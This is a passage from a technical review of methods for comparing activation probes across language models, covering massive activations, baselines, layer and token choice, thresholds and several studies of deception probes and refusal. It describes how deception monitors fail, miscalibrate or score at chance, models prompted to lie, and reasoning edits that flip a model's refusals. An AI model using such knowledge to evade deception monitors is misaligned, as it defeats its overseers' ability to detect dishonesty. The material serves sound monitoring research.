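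Many language models have such coordinates. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced these massive activations through Llama and Qwen models. One or two early sublayers write huge values into a few coordinates, the residual stream carries them through the middle of the network, and late sublayers cancel them by writing values of the opposite sign. Massive activations occur mainly at the first token and at delimiters such as full stops. In all seven models tested, over 98% of vocabulary tokens triggered them when placed first in the text. Two evaluators can therefore get quite different statistics from the same model if only one leaves out the first token.

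At token positions that carry the content of a text, Reblitz-Richardson found that the largest coordinate held 59% of the variance in Qwen2.5-7B and 32% in Llama-3.1-8B, but only 1.4% in OLMo-3-7B. The participation ratio summarises how widely the variance is spread:

$$\text{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the variances along the principal axes of the activations, which are perpendicular directions chosen so that the activations are uncorrelated along them. Four axes with a variance of 1 each give a ratio of 4. If one of them has a variance of 100 instead, the ratio drops to 1.06, because almost all the variation now lies along one line.

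| Model | Largest coordinate's share | PR, raw | PR, standardised | Random-direction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59% | 1.0 | 39 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 1.5 | 89 | 0.36 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 1.4% | 43 | 94 | 0.26 |

The raw ratios for Qwen and Llama are too low for a single large coordinate to explain. When one coordinate has 59% of the variance, the ratio can still be as high as 2.9, and when it has 32%, the ratio can be almost 10. Several coordinates probably vary together and so count as a single axis. Sun and colleagues did find that massive coordinates rise together in nearly fixed proportions.

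### When random directions look meaningful

The last column of the table comes from a test of whether a concept lies within a subspace, which is the set of all combinations of a few chosen directions. Reblitz-Richardson built a "moral subspace" from three difference-of-means directions, each from a different dataset of moral and neutral texts. The projection fraction of another direction, such as refusal, is the length of its part inside the subspace divided by its full length.

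To judge whether a projection fraction is high, the test compares it with those of random directions whose coordinates vary and correlate as the model's activations do. The baseline is the 95th percentile of the random directions' fractions. In Qwen it is 0.92, so even a direction with nine-tenths of its length in the moral subspace would fall below it. The subspace and most of the random directions lie mainly along the massive coordinates, so they overlap regardless of what the subspace is supposed to represent.

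Llama's baseline of 0.36 is much closer to OLMo-3's than to Qwen's. The problem is clearer in the baseline for the cosine between two directions, which Reblitz-Richardson puts at 0.90 for Llama and 0.995 for Qwen. In Qwen, directions from two different moral datasets had a cosine of 0.90. Random directions often score higher, so this value doesn't suggest, as it normally would, that the two directions represent much the same thing.

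The main remedy is to standardise each coordinate, as for probes, using a matched sample of activations that excludes tokens with massive activations. In the three-coordinate example, with standard deviations of 100, 1 and 1, the two directions become (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), and their cosine falls from 0.9999 to 0.5. Standardising raised the participation ratio from 1.0 to 39 in Qwen and from 1.5 to 89 in Llama. OLMo-3, which had no dominant coordinate, serves as a control, and the conclusions about it were the same with and without standardising.

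Another remedy is to delete every coordinate that holds more than 5% of the variance. The two remedies gave opposite answers to one question, whether refusal lies in the moral subspace. After standardising, refusal had a projection fraction of 0.20, above the control directions at 0.10. After deleting the large coordinates, refusal scored 0.21, but the controls scored between 0.45 and 0.55. The answers differ because the control values changed, while the refusal value hardly did. The two remedies also gave opposite answers in Llama.

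Reblitz-Richardson concludes that no adjustment to the baseline can settle such a case, and that the evaluator should change the prompt format or read a different token. A drawback of standardising is that it also removes differences in variance that may be real.

Changing the token can create a different problem. At the last control token before the reply, where activations appear to determine whether a chat model refuses, the space is narrow, which makes chance overlaps large. The participation ratio there was between about 9 and 15 in all four models tested (the fourth was GPT-OSS-20B). On OLMo-3, moral directions held out from the subspace should have projected strongly onto it, but they scored between 0.40 and 0.47, below the random baseline of 0.557. A low score for refusal at this token therefore can't show that refusal lies outside the moral subspace. A massive activation doesn't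 explain the high baseline, since the largest coordinate here held only 0.2% of the variance, and standardising lowered the baseline only to 0.52.

A low participation ratio is a warning, but it isn't conclusive. GPT-OSS-20B also had a low ratio at this token, yet its held-out moral directions scored 0.53 against a baseline of 0.48. The comparison with known positive cases is the better test.

Two directions taken from the same token can still be compared with each other, provided that each model has its own baseline. Reblitz-Richardson measured the cosine between the direction for refusing and the direction for judging something morally wrong:

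| Model | Cosine | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.08 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.32 | 0.42 |

The cosines between refusal and moral judgement are not evidence of a link in any of the three models, because all of them are below what random directions reach. Qwen's result is the least secure. Its cosine is three or four times as large as the others and only slightly below the random level, by a margin that depends on standardising.

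All these measurements of directions, and the 3.05, come from a single author's research programme, and no other group has replicated them. The programme documents six ways measurements failed, each demonstrated on only one or two of its four models. One was an apparent difference between Llama and OLMo that depended on the layer. The correction for output norm needs little further support, because it follows from the block equation and anyone can check it with a reconstruction. The variance shares and baselines depend on the text and tokens sampled, so evaluators should remeasure them on their own data.

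The programme's past errors are a reason for caution. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates*, an earlier paper by the same author, reported that a measure of how fragile representations are differed by a factor of 7 to 15 between early and late layers. After Reblitz-Richardson rescaled the activations by their root-mean-square size, the factor fell to about 2. The author found the error only when rereading the results after publication, and other failures beyond the six listed may have gone unnoticed.

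### Is normalisation the cause?

OLMo-3 uses output norm and has no dominant coordinate, while Qwen and Llama are pre-norm and have one. It is tempting to blame the difference on normalisation, and controlled experiments do show that its placement can matter. Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and changed one thing at a time:

| Training run | Largest activation |
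|---|---|
| Pre-norm, standard settings | 3,818 |
| Pre-norm, no weight decay | 12,275 |
| Pre-norm, twice as many training tokens | 1,848 |
| Pre-norm, a quarter of the learning rate | 1,447 |
| Double norm | 520 |
| Output norm, with inputs normalised only for queries and keys | 92 |

The last design closely resembles OLMo 3's, and its largest activation was about forty times smaller than the pre-norm model's. Sun and colleagues explain that normalising a sublayer's output limits how large a value it can write at once. Baroni and colleagues found something related in GPT-2 Medium. With LayerNorm, the length of the first token's vector grew to about 3,600, but in the version without it, the length stayed between about 300 and 500. (Their fine-tuning included a penalty on uneven vector sizes, though they saw the same change without it.)

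But training settings also have large effects within a single design. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each training step, made a threefold difference in the pre-norm runs. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, varied weight decay in a small pre-norm model. The peak size of the massive activation was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the decay setting, so quadrupling the decay would about halve the peak.

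These results do not show that normalisation placement caused the difference between Qwen, Llama and OLMo-3, because the released models also differ in their data, optimiser settings and length of training. Qwen and Llama also differ considerably from each other, although both are pre-norm. In addition, the experiments measured the largest activation rather than a coordinate's share of the variance.

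Which coordinates are massive depends partly on chance in training. McClendon and colleagues compared three versions of Pythia-410m that differed only in their random seed, and found that they shared none of their three largest coordinates. The dominant coordinate in Llama-3.1-8B is number 788, but a script that deletes coordinate 788 might do nothing useful on a retrained copy of the same model. The evaluator has to find the large coordinates again in each model.

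### A pattern that survives the change of design

Some findings about contributions do carry over between designs. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured the cosine between what one layer adds to the residual stream and what the next layer adds, averaged over about 100,000 tokens. If layers only built on earlier layers' output, the cosine should be zero or positive. In models from five of seven families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), it averaged about −0.2 between neighbouring layers, mostly in the first two-thirds of the network, which means that on average each layer partly cancels what the previous one added.

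A cosine of −0.2 is large for a space with 4,096 coordinates, where the cosine between unrelated random vectors is typically within 0.02 of zero. Real layer outputs are less varied than random vectors, so Patrawala and colleagues also compared unrelated outputs from the same two layers. Against that stricter baseline, a typical case of cancellation was still about three standard deviations from the average. When they doubled one layer's contribution during a run, the next layer opposed it more strongly, which suggests that the next layer responds directly to the previous layer's output.

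Normalisation doesn't seem to be the main cause of the effect. It could contribute, because a sublayer that reads a normalised copy of the stream has no information about the stream's length and might write too much, leaving the next layer to correct it. But if this were the main cause, the effect should be weaker in Gemma 2, which normalises its updates, and in OLMo 2, whose sublayers read the raw stream. Patrawala and colleagues found it in both, and it was more pronounced in Gemma 2 than in the pre-norm Gemma 1. It was absent from GPT-2, which is also pre-norm, and from Microsoft's Phi models. The architecture alone doesn't produce it either, since in the original OLMo 7B it was missing 5% of the way through training and had begun to appear by 21%.

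Their measurement also suits comparisons between designs. It calculates a layer's contribution by subtracting the stream before the layer from the stream after it, so in OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 the result already includes any normalisation of the update, and the overshoot seen in OLMo-3 can't occur. The pattern affects how to interpret an attribution in any of the five families. If layer 10 writes a strong deception signal, layer 11 may cancel part of it, so an evaluator should check how much of the signal remains a layer later before assuming the model goes on to use it.

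## What must be matched before two models' scores are compared?

Besides normalisation, the evaluator has to choose a layer and a token in each model, and a scale for the scores. A mismatch in any of these choices can produce a gap like the one between 0.95 and 0.85, even if both models are equally easy to monitor.

### Layers

The simplest convention, reading the same layer number in both models, works badly when the models differ in depth. Layer 20 is past the middle of a 32-layer model but only a quarter of the way through an 80-layer one. If a label becomes readable halfway through both models, a probe at layer 20 would detect it only in the 32-layer model.

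Matching relative depth fixes this, but it assumes that models do the same work at the same fraction of their depth. Vigneaux and colleagues' syntax probes are a counterexample. They peaked 63% of the way through GPT-2-base but 29% of the way through GPT-J, so an evaluator who read GPT-J at 63% would be about ten blocks past its peak.

The assumption can fail within a family too. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, fine-tuned several small models to track how deeply brackets are nested at each point in a sequence. At every layer, Jiang trained a probe for the nesting depth, deleted the probe's direction from the activations and measured how far the model's own accuracy fell. The deletion did most damage at a relative depth of 0.64 in Pythia-160M and 0.39 in Pythia-410M, which share an architecture. (The damage varied a lot between the four training runs of each model, so the exact peaks are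 uncertain.)

A third convention is to compare each model at its best layer. This suits the question of how well a monitor could do on each model, because a poor choice of layer doesn't lower either score. But choosing the layer on the test data can inflate the scores, especially for models with more layers. Suppose a probe's true AUROC is 0.80 at every layer, and limited test data adds independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.03. The best of 32 layers would then score about 0.86 on average, and the best of 80 about 0.87.

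The inflation also depends on the amount of test data, which can differ between models. In one test by Hollinsworth and colleagues, where a hint led models to change their answers, the number of usable question pairs ranged from 197 to 601 per model. Sampling errors are about 1.7 times larger with 197 pairs than with 601. If the error of 0.03 applied to 601 pairs, the best of 32 layers would reach about 0.91 with 197. The errors of neighbouring layers are correlated, which reduces the inflation but doesn't remove it. Choosing the layer on separate validation data and using the test data once avoids the inflation.

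The choice of "best layer" can also be arbitrary. In Jiang's four-layer models, the bracket probe reached 100% at two or more consecutive layers, so the choice between them depended on the training run. For Mamba, a recurrent alternative to the transformer, the best layer was layer 2 in some runs and layer 3 in others. Deleting the probe's direction removed 12% to 14% of the model's above-chance accuracy at layer 2 and none at layer 3. Averaging the runs would have made this difference between layers look like variation between models. Jiang's rule is to take the shallowest layer within half a percentage point of the maximum.

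The layer where a probe is most accurate is not necessarily the layer where the model depends most on the information the probe detects. In Pythia-160M, the bracket probe was most accurate at the last layer (layer 11, counting from zero), but deleting its direction did the most damage at layer 7, where accuracy fell by 30 points. In every case Jiang checked, a new probe trained after the deletion recovered the original accuracy. The deletion therefore shows how much the model relies on one direction, but not whether it needs the information.

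### Reading after the decision

Two models with the same number of layers can still be at different stages of a decision at the same layer. Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B each have 32 layers, so layer 16 is at the same relative depth in both. Reblitz-Richardson used that layer to compare how the two models decide to refuse a request.

The comparison used pairs of requests that differ in harmful content. Reblitz-Richardson copied the residual stream from one request's run into the other's (activation patching), either adding or removing harm, and measured the change in refusal. An asymmetry score compares the two effects and is positive when adding harm changes refusal more than removing it does.

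| Layer patched | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-3-7B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | +0.82 | −0.20 | 1.03 |
| 12 | −0.28 | −0.54 | 0.26 |

At layer 16 the gap was 1.03, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 1.61. It looked as if, in Llama but not in OLMo, harmful content could trigger refusal but removing that content couldn't reverse it.

Reblitz-Richardson repeated the harm-removing patch at several layers to find where each model commits to refusing, after which changing its representation of the request has little effect on refusal. In Llama, the patch consistently lowered refusal at layers 8, 12 and 14 (by 0.12, 0.11 and 0.20), but by only 0.014 at layer 16. In OLMo, it still lowered refusal by 0.62 at layer 16. Llama therefore commits somewhere between layers 14 and 16, and OLMo at layer 16 or later.

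At layer 12, before either model commits, the gap shrinks to 0.26. Reblitz-Richardson gives no interval for this figure, and Llama's interval at that layer, from −0.47 to +0.03, includes zero, so it is unclear whether any asymmetry gap remains. The models did still differ on another measure at layer 12, where a patch restricted to a small set of moral directions reproduced 85% of the full patch's effect on refusal in Llama but only 43% in OLMo.

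An ordinary probe can't locate the point at which a model commits to a decision. In GPT-OSS-20B, harmful and harmless requests were almost perfectly separable from the start of the model's reasoning, yet Reblitz-Richardson could still change whether it refused by writing part of that reasoning for it. Finding the layer where each model commits requires intervening at several of its layers, and the result applies only to the decision tested. For example, the layer at which Llama commits to refusing is weak evidence of where it would commit to a lie. Comparing Llama and OLMo at layer 12 is an imperfect match, because that layer may be much closer to the commitment in Llama than in OLMo.

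### Tokens

Evaluators often take the readout at the last token before the reply, but which token that is depends on the chat template, the fixed pattern of control tokens that marks who is speaking. In one model family it may be a marker that names the assistant, and in another it may be a line break after that marker. A reasoning model's template may also open a block for the chain of thought, so the next token begins the reasoning rather than the answer.

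Templates can also change what comes before the read position. By default, the Qwen3.5 and Nemotron-3 templates remove earlier reasoning from the conversation, while Kimi K3's keeps it. If an evaluator asks each model a follow-up question and reads its activations at the answer, only Kimi K3's activations can draw directly on the reasoning text. In the test with hints, Hollinsworth and colleagues found that keeping the reasoning raised every probe's AUROC on Nemotron-3 and Kimi K3. The template probably doesn't explain why the larger probe designs beat the simple ones on Kimi K3, because those designs had no such advantage on Nemotron-3 when the researchers kept its reasoning too.

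Tokenizer differences cause smaller shifts in scores. If "dishonestly" is one token in one model and three in another, an average over tokens gives the word three times the weight in the second model. A 256-token window covers more text in the model with longer tokens. The final full stop may have its own token in one model and share a token with the following line break in another. Matching positions by text is safer, for example by reading the token that contains the last character of the same sentence in each model.

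These differences matter because activations at different positions carry different information. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared six open-weight base models (two sizes of Gemma 3, Qwen3, OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus) with their post-trained versions, which their developers had trained further to follow instructions and hold conversations. Each model read a German text, then a question about whether a human or an AI had written it, and then a cue for the answer. The activations at the text's tokens cannot depend on the question, because it comes later. The activations at the last position combine information about the text and the question with the preparation of an answer.

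Probes at the last position, two-thirds of the way through the network, separated human from AI texts with a median performance equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.83 on short chat messages, 0.97 on newspaper articles and nearly 1 on textbook summaries. The models' own answers were often near or below chance, and post-training made them worse on average, by an amount equivalent to AUROC falling from 0.50 to about 0.41.

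Laubrock tested whether post-training had changed the representation itself by training probes on one version of each model and testing them on the other, after standardising each version's activations separately. Laubrock concludes that post-training mainly changed how the model used the representation to answer, though in several cases it also changed the representation. In an experiment on OLMo 2, about 2,000 labelled examples in the training data were enough to shift the answers, while probe results at the text positions changed little.

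Activation patching points to the same split between positions. In OLMo 2 and Apertus, Laubrock swapped activations between the base model and its first post-trained version while both judged the textbook summaries. From the middle layers on, swapping activations at the positions after the text carried over the change in answers, but swapping them at the text's own positions did not. In one of the two models, the text positions also contributed in earlier layers.

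Differences in post-training show most at the last position, so it is a poor place to compare what two models represent about a text. To compare what each model has recognised, the evaluator should take the readout at the text's tokens. The last position is better for studying what a model is about to answer, but then both models should receive the same prompt. For the post-trained Gemma 3 12B, replacing a plain prompt with the chat template lowered the AUROC equivalent of its answers on the textbook summaries from 0.68 to 0.58. A base model normally works without a template, so comparing it with a chat model that uses one mixes the effects of training and prompt.

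### Alarm thresholds

Rescaling a probe's scores doesn't change its AUROC, but it can make a fixed alarm threshold fail. Suppose a probe on one model scores three honest answers 1, 2 and 3 and two deceptive ones 4 and 5. A threshold of 3.5 separates the two groups. In a second model the activations are twice as large, so the same probe weights give 2, 4 and 6 for the honest answers and 8 and 10 for the deceptive ones. The AUROC is still 1, but the threshold of 3.5 raises an alarm on two of the three honest answers. If the activations are instead half as large as in the first model, the deceptive answers score 2 and 2.5, and the alarm misses both.

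The usual solution is to recalibrate each model's threshold to the same false alarm rate and then compare how many deceptive answers each probe catches. Calibrating to a low rate requires many honest conversations. With only 100, a threshold set for a 1% rate depends on a single conversation. Even if a threshold raises no false alarms in 300 new honest conversations, we can conclude only that its true rate is probably below 1%, because the rule of three gives an approximate 95% upper limit of 3 divided by the number of conversations.

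The source of the honest data also matters. Hollinsworth and colleagues set each detector's threshold at the 99th percentile of its scores on the negative cases in the test set. This gives all detectors the same false alarm rate, so their detection rates are comparable. But it doesn't show that anyone could have chosen those thresholds in advance, and Gao's monitors missed their intended rates when the threshold came from separate data.

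### Chance, floors and ceilings

Scores also need a common zero point. An accuracy of 0.75 is modest when there are two equally common classes, since guessing gives 0.50. With eleven classes, guessing gives only about 0.09. The standard correction for an accuracy $a$ and a chance level $c$ is

$$\text{corrected score}=\frac{a-c}{1-c}$$

The correction for chance subtracts chance accuracy from the score and divides by one minus chance accuracy. An accuracy of 0.75 on two classes becomes 0.25/0.50, or 0.5, and an accuracy of 0.55 on eleven classes becomes 0.46/0.91, also about 0.5. Jiang uses this correction to compare a two-class task with the eleven-class bracket task. The same formula works for AUROC, with 0.5 as chance, and turns the evaluator's 0.95 and 0.85 into 0.90 and 0.70. If some of the $K$ classes are much more common than others, always guessing the most common class gives an accuracy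 above $1/K$, so balanced accuracy is a better starting point. On a bracket-counting task with real Python code, Jiang found that raw and balanced accuracy differed by up to 0.55.

Chance assumes a guesser who never sees the input. But a classifier that sees only the words can often do much better than chance, without any access to the model. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore measures a probe's score between two reference points. The floor is the best score that a declared set of simple inputs allows, such as counts of words or letter sequences. The ceiling is the best score that the full input allows, and the gap between the two is the headroom. The normalised score is the share of the headroom that the probe recovers:

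$$U=\frac{\text{probe score}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}$$

With a floor at chance and a ceiling of 1, this is the ordinary chance correction.

Garg's reanalysis of Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello, shows how much the choice of floor can affect a probe's score. A linear probe classified each square as black, white or empty with an accuracy of 0.74. Chance was 0.46, which gives a normalised score of 0.52. But a classifier that used only who had placed each disc, and ignored the rule that flips captured discs, reached 0.80. Against that floor, the probe's normalised score is (0.74 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80), or −0.30, so its accuracy is no evidence that the model tracks the flips. When the labels were "mine", "theirs" and "empty", a linear probe reached 0.99 against a floor of 0.81, which suggests that the model tracks the flips.

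Results for language models are similarly mixed. Published probes for a user's age, gender, education and economic status scored between 0.94 and 0.98 on Llama 2, but classifiers given only the conversation's text scored between 0.92 and 0.98. The role-played users had made their attributes obvious, so we can't tell from the scores whether the model represents those attributes internally. A probe for true and false statements did clearly outperform a text classifier. After both were trained on statements that compare numbers, the probe scored 0.97 on statements about Spanish–English translations, while the classifier scored at chance.

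Laubrock's texts have a similar problem. On the short chats, a classifier based on word frequencies reached the equivalent of an AUROC of 0.89, higher than the typical probe's.

If both models read identical texts, a text classifier's score gives them the same floor, and subtracting it can't change which one scores higher. Deception tests often use each model's own answers, so the floors can differ. Suppose a text classifier scores 0.90 on the first model's answers and 0.60 on the second's. The first model's probe has the higher raw score, 0.95 against 0.85, but with a ceiling of 1 it recovers only half of its headroom (0.05 out of 0.10), while the second model's probe recovers 63% (0.25 out of 0.40).

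Ceilings can move too, so a lower score does not always mean a worse representation. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies, a task for which the exact reference points are known. When the data became noisier, the main probe's score (the share of variance it explained) fell from 0.64 to 0.40. But the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so the share of headroom recovered went from 0.78 to 0.82. The noisier data contained less information, and the model used about the same share of it as before.

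For most language-model probes nobody knows the ceiling, so Garg sets it to 1, which can only lower the normalised score. If two models' test sets have different true ceilings, this penalises the model with the lower ceiling. The floor depends on the choice of baseline. A strong language model that reads the whole text would set a higher floor than word counts, and Gao's argument implies that an ideal reader would leave a probe on a single model no room to score above the floor. Garg recommends naming the baseline before looking at the probe scores and, where there is no single right choice, reporting several baselines of increasing strength.

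Identical prompts don't guarantee an equally difficult test, because the same request can be a borderline case for one model and an obvious refusal for another. Reblitz-Richardson wrote reasoning for GPT-OSS-20B that suggested a harmless request was harmful, and the model refused all 7 such requests. Reasoning that weakly excused a harmful request made it comply in 0 of 7 cases, but the model had refused those requests firmly from the start, so weak excuses had little chance of showing an effect. Stronger excuses made it comply in 6 of 10 cases, which shows that reasoning could move the model towards compliance as well as refusal.

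### Control tasks

Control tasks, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019, are an older remedy than floors. They measure what the probe can learn by itself, whereas floors measure what can be predicted from the input alone. Each distinct word gets a random label, which it keeps wherever it appears, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 0.97 on the real task and 0.92 on the control task has a selectivity of only 0.05, so its high score is weak evidence about the model.

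Control tasks are stricter than shuffling the labels of individual examples. Laubrock shuffled labels within groups of related texts, and the probes then scored at chance on held-out texts, which shows that their scores on the real labels didn't come simply from memorising training examples. In a control task, the same words appear in the test data with the same random labels, so a probe can score well by memorising them.

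A probe's capacity to memorise can differ between two models even when the probe design is the same, because the probe has a weight for every coordinate it reads. Hollinsworth and colleagues' set of six linear probes has 12,294 parameters on the smallest Qwen3.5 model and 49,158 on Nemotron-3 Ultra. A control task on each model would show whether the extra parameters matter.

### The FIBS recipe

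Hollinsworth and colleagues handle several of these choices with care in their work on the FIBS dataset, a collection of about 163,000 transcripts labelled for knowing falsehoods. They read every model at six relative depths, 0.30, 0.42, 0.55, 0.67, 0.80 and 0.90, rounded to the nearest layer. In a 32-layer model these are layers 10, 13, 18, 21, 26 and 29. The linear probe at layer $\ell$ computes

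$$s_\ell=\frac{w_\ell\cdot h_\ell}{\kappa_\ell}+b_\ell$$

where $\kappa_\ell$ is the typical length of the vectors at that layer, measured on 512 training examples. Dividing by $\kappa_\ell$ puts small and large activations on a similar scale before training. Unlike RMSNorm, this keeps the differences in length between tokens.

The linear readout then averages over layers, leaving out any layer whose probe's training loss stays above 0.6. Guessing gives a loss of about 0.69, so the rule excludes only probes that have barely learned anything. All six layers passed in the final probes. The rule uses only training data, so the test set does not influence the choice of layers. Every model has the same number of candidate layers.

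The token is also well defined. After the response under test, the researchers add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", fill in the answer "Yes." or "No." themselves, and read the last token before the end-of-turn marker. They turn each probe's score into a probability, subtract the value for the truthful answer from the value for the lie, and average the differences. Anything about the conversation that raises both values equally cancels out.

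The recipe still can't guarantee that the six layers serve the same function in every model. If Llama computes the refusal decision by the middle of the network and OLMo computes it later, a depth of 0.55 could fall after the decision in Llama but before it in OLMo. Averaging over six depths makes the result less sensitive to any one of them, but it doesn't match layers by function.

Dividing by a typical length also leaves massive activations in place. Suppose the typical vector is (100, 1) in one model and (1, 1) in another, and the signal is in the second coordinate. Dividing each vector by its length gives about (1, 0.01) and (0.71, 0.71), so the signal is about 70 times smaller in the first model. A probe can compensate with a larger weight, but it may not learn that weight within a fixed amount of training.

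Finally, the models differ in how much of the probes' training text they wrote. Qwen3.5-122B wrote 3% of it and Nemotron-3 Super 0.7%, while the other models wrote none, so most of the probes were trained entirely on other models' lies. The two shares are probably too small to matter much.

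## What have safety comparisons across model families shown?

Researchers have compared internal readouts of deception, danger recognition and refusal across models from several developers. Few of these comparisons isolate the effect of architecture, because the models usually also differ in size, training and the text they wrote. Some of the most useful evidence comes from comparisons within a single model family, where scores can vary widely even though the architecture stays the same.

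### Deception probes and model size

Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) found in *Caught in the Act* that probes detect deception better in larger models. They took multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, reduced each to one right and one wrong option, and had every model write arguments for both. At each layer, they trained a linear probe on the residual stream at the argument's last token to predict whether the model was defending the wrong option.

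According to the abstract, the probes were at chance on 1.5B models, reached 70% to 80% accuracy on models from about 7B up, and exceeded 90% on their reasoning versions. The figure above 90% comes from only one model, a 7B Qwen that DeepSeek had trained further for reasoning. A 1.5B model with the same kind of training stayed below 70%. The abstract also mentions Llama, but all six models in the methods section are from the Qwen2.5 family, including DeepSeek's two versions. The study therefore provides no evidence about Llama and doesn't compare architectures.

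The trend with size may partly reflect differences in the models' ability to identify the correct answer. The same prompt, used for both right and wrong options, told the model to argue persuasively for the given option regardless of the facts. A model that can't identify the correct answer can't tell which of its arguments is deceptive, so a probe may have nothing to detect.

Each model also wrote its own test material. Boxo and colleagues classed 66.5% of the 1.5B model's responses as deceptive, compared with 79.2% for the 14B model, because small models were worse at arguing for the option they were given. The texts also seem to have varied in difficulty. GPT-4o, judging from the text alone, was usually 10 to 20 points more accurate than the smaller GPT-4o-mini, but the gap narrowed on arguments written by the reasoning models.

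One comparison in the study holds the architecture fixed. The probe reached about 80% on the ordinary 7B Qwen and about 90% on DeepSeek's version of it. Both models have normalisation in the same place, so the gap must come from the further training or the different arguments that resulted from it. If the two models had come from different developers, an evaluator might well have attributed the gap to architecture.

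Boxo and colleagues also counted the directions that carry information about deception. They trained a probe, deleted its direction from the activations, trained another, and repeated this until accuracy fell to chance. This took about 20 rounds for the 3B Qwen and nearly 100 for the 14B Qwen and the 7B DeepSeek model. But each round removes one dimension, and larger models have more dimensions, so comparing models by this count would require adjusting for width.

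### Four sizes of Gemma

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* also varies model size, but within Gemma 3, and it finds no weakness in small models. Its main dataset pairs 1,000 factual questions with system prompts that ask for either honest or deliberately false answers, and the probe was nearly perfect on this dataset even with the 1B model. Because the prompt itself tells the model to lie, a model can represent the difference between the honest and deceptive cases without knowing the answer.

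The probe seems to detect the instruction to lie. Between 29% and 41% of the supposedly deceptive answers were correct, because the model failed to lie or did not comply. On both the 4B and 27B models, the probe scored at least 0.998 whether or not the lie succeeded.

All four models score at the ceiling on the clean test, so it can't rank them. The paper therefore tested the original probes on the models' answers in eight styles, such as those of a pirate or a robot. It later repeated the test on two of the models. The last two columns of the table give the average AUROC over the eight styles for probes trained without styled text.

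| Gemma 3 model | Clean test | Best layer | Styles, first test | Styles, second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.999 | 8 of 26 | 0.652 | not run |
| 4B | 0.998 | 33 of 34 | 0.759 | 0.910 |
| 12B | 0.999 | 23 of 48 | 0.609 | not run |
| 27B | 1.000 | 27 of 62 | 0.485 | 0.918 |

In the first test, the largest model looks the hardest to monitor. The paper attributes this to narrow training data, since adding four of the styles to the training set raised the average on the other four to 0.979 for the 4B model and 0.983 for the 27B model. But on those other four styles, the second test's 27B probe scored 0.921 without any styled training data, up from 0.485 in the first test. The paper attributes this difference to reading layer 34 instead of layer 27. If that is right, the choice of layer accounts for most of the 27B model's improvement, and the extra training data adds only about 0.06.

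The 4B model's score also rose between the tests, although the paper reports no change of layer for that model, so something else may have differed. The 27B model's apparent disadvantage disappeared even though the model itself had not changed.

The depths of the best layers are weak evidence of where Gemma represents deception. They are scattered from 31% to 97% of the way through the network. Resampling the data gave uncertainty intervals that covered most of the network, as expected when many layers score almost perfectly. For the 1B model, the best layer, layer 8, was the earliest one allowed, because the search skipped the first 30% of layers.

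Changing the test data had an even larger effect. When the probes were tested on questions from MASK, a benchmark in which a model's statement contradicts its own belief, the AUROC was 0.217 for the 1B model, 0.215 for the 4B, 0.753 for the 12B and 0.147 for the 27B. A score far below 0.5 means the probe usually ranks honest answers as more deceptive than deceptive ones. These differences arose within one family and from one training recipe, so a similar difference between Gemma and Llama would not by itself point to architecture. The paper calls for replication in families such as Llama 4 and Qwen 3 before anyone generalises from its results.

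The paper's comparison between the probe and a text-only classifier is also misleading across model sizes. The probe's lead grew from 0.442 on the 1B model to 0.522 on the 27B, which the paper presents as a sign that larger models encode deception in ways that differ more from the surface text. But the text classifier scored below 0.5 on the 12B and 27B models. If those scores were counted as chance, the lead would be about 0.5 for both.

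### Two families at the same relative depth

In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) mainly studied how confident models claim to be when they deceive, but they also trained probes on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They had GPT-5-Nano read each response along with its reasoning and label the response deceptive or not. They then showed each response to the model that had written it and asked whether it was deceptive. The probes used the residual stream just before the model answered to predict GPT-5-Nano's label.

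The best layers were 48 of 64 in Qwen and 18 of 24 in GPT-OSS, both exactly three-quarters of the way through. This is encouraging for evaluators who match layers by relative depth, but the result comes from only one pair of models on one task.

| AUROC for recognising a deceptive response | Qwen3-32B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic probe, answer only | 0.943 | 0.960 |
| Logistic probe, reasoning and answer | 0.932 | 0.976 |
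| The model's own stated verdict | 0.877 | 0.922 |
| 95th percentile of random directions, answer only | 0.757 | 0.841 |

GPT-OSS scores higher in every row, including the one for random directions. The test itself may be easier for GPT-OSS, since even a random direction separates the classes better in that model. Each model judged its own responses, and GPT-5-Nano had labelled 56% of Qwen's as deceptive but only 32% of GPT-OSS's. GPT-OSS's lead of 0.017 to 0.044 on the probe is therefore weak evidence that it represents deception more clearly.

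Asad and colleagues next asked whether the same directions were active while the models were writing the deceptive responses. They averaged the activations over each response and compared a deceptive with a non-deceptive response to the same item. The answer-only probes scored the deceptive response higher in 66% to 69% of pairs. The 95th percentile for random directions was 73% in Qwen and 82% in GPT-OSS, so there was no evidence of a signal beyond chance in either model. A few components dominated the averaged activations, and the largest tracked response length. The directions that worked well just before a verdict may have been hard to detect in these averages.

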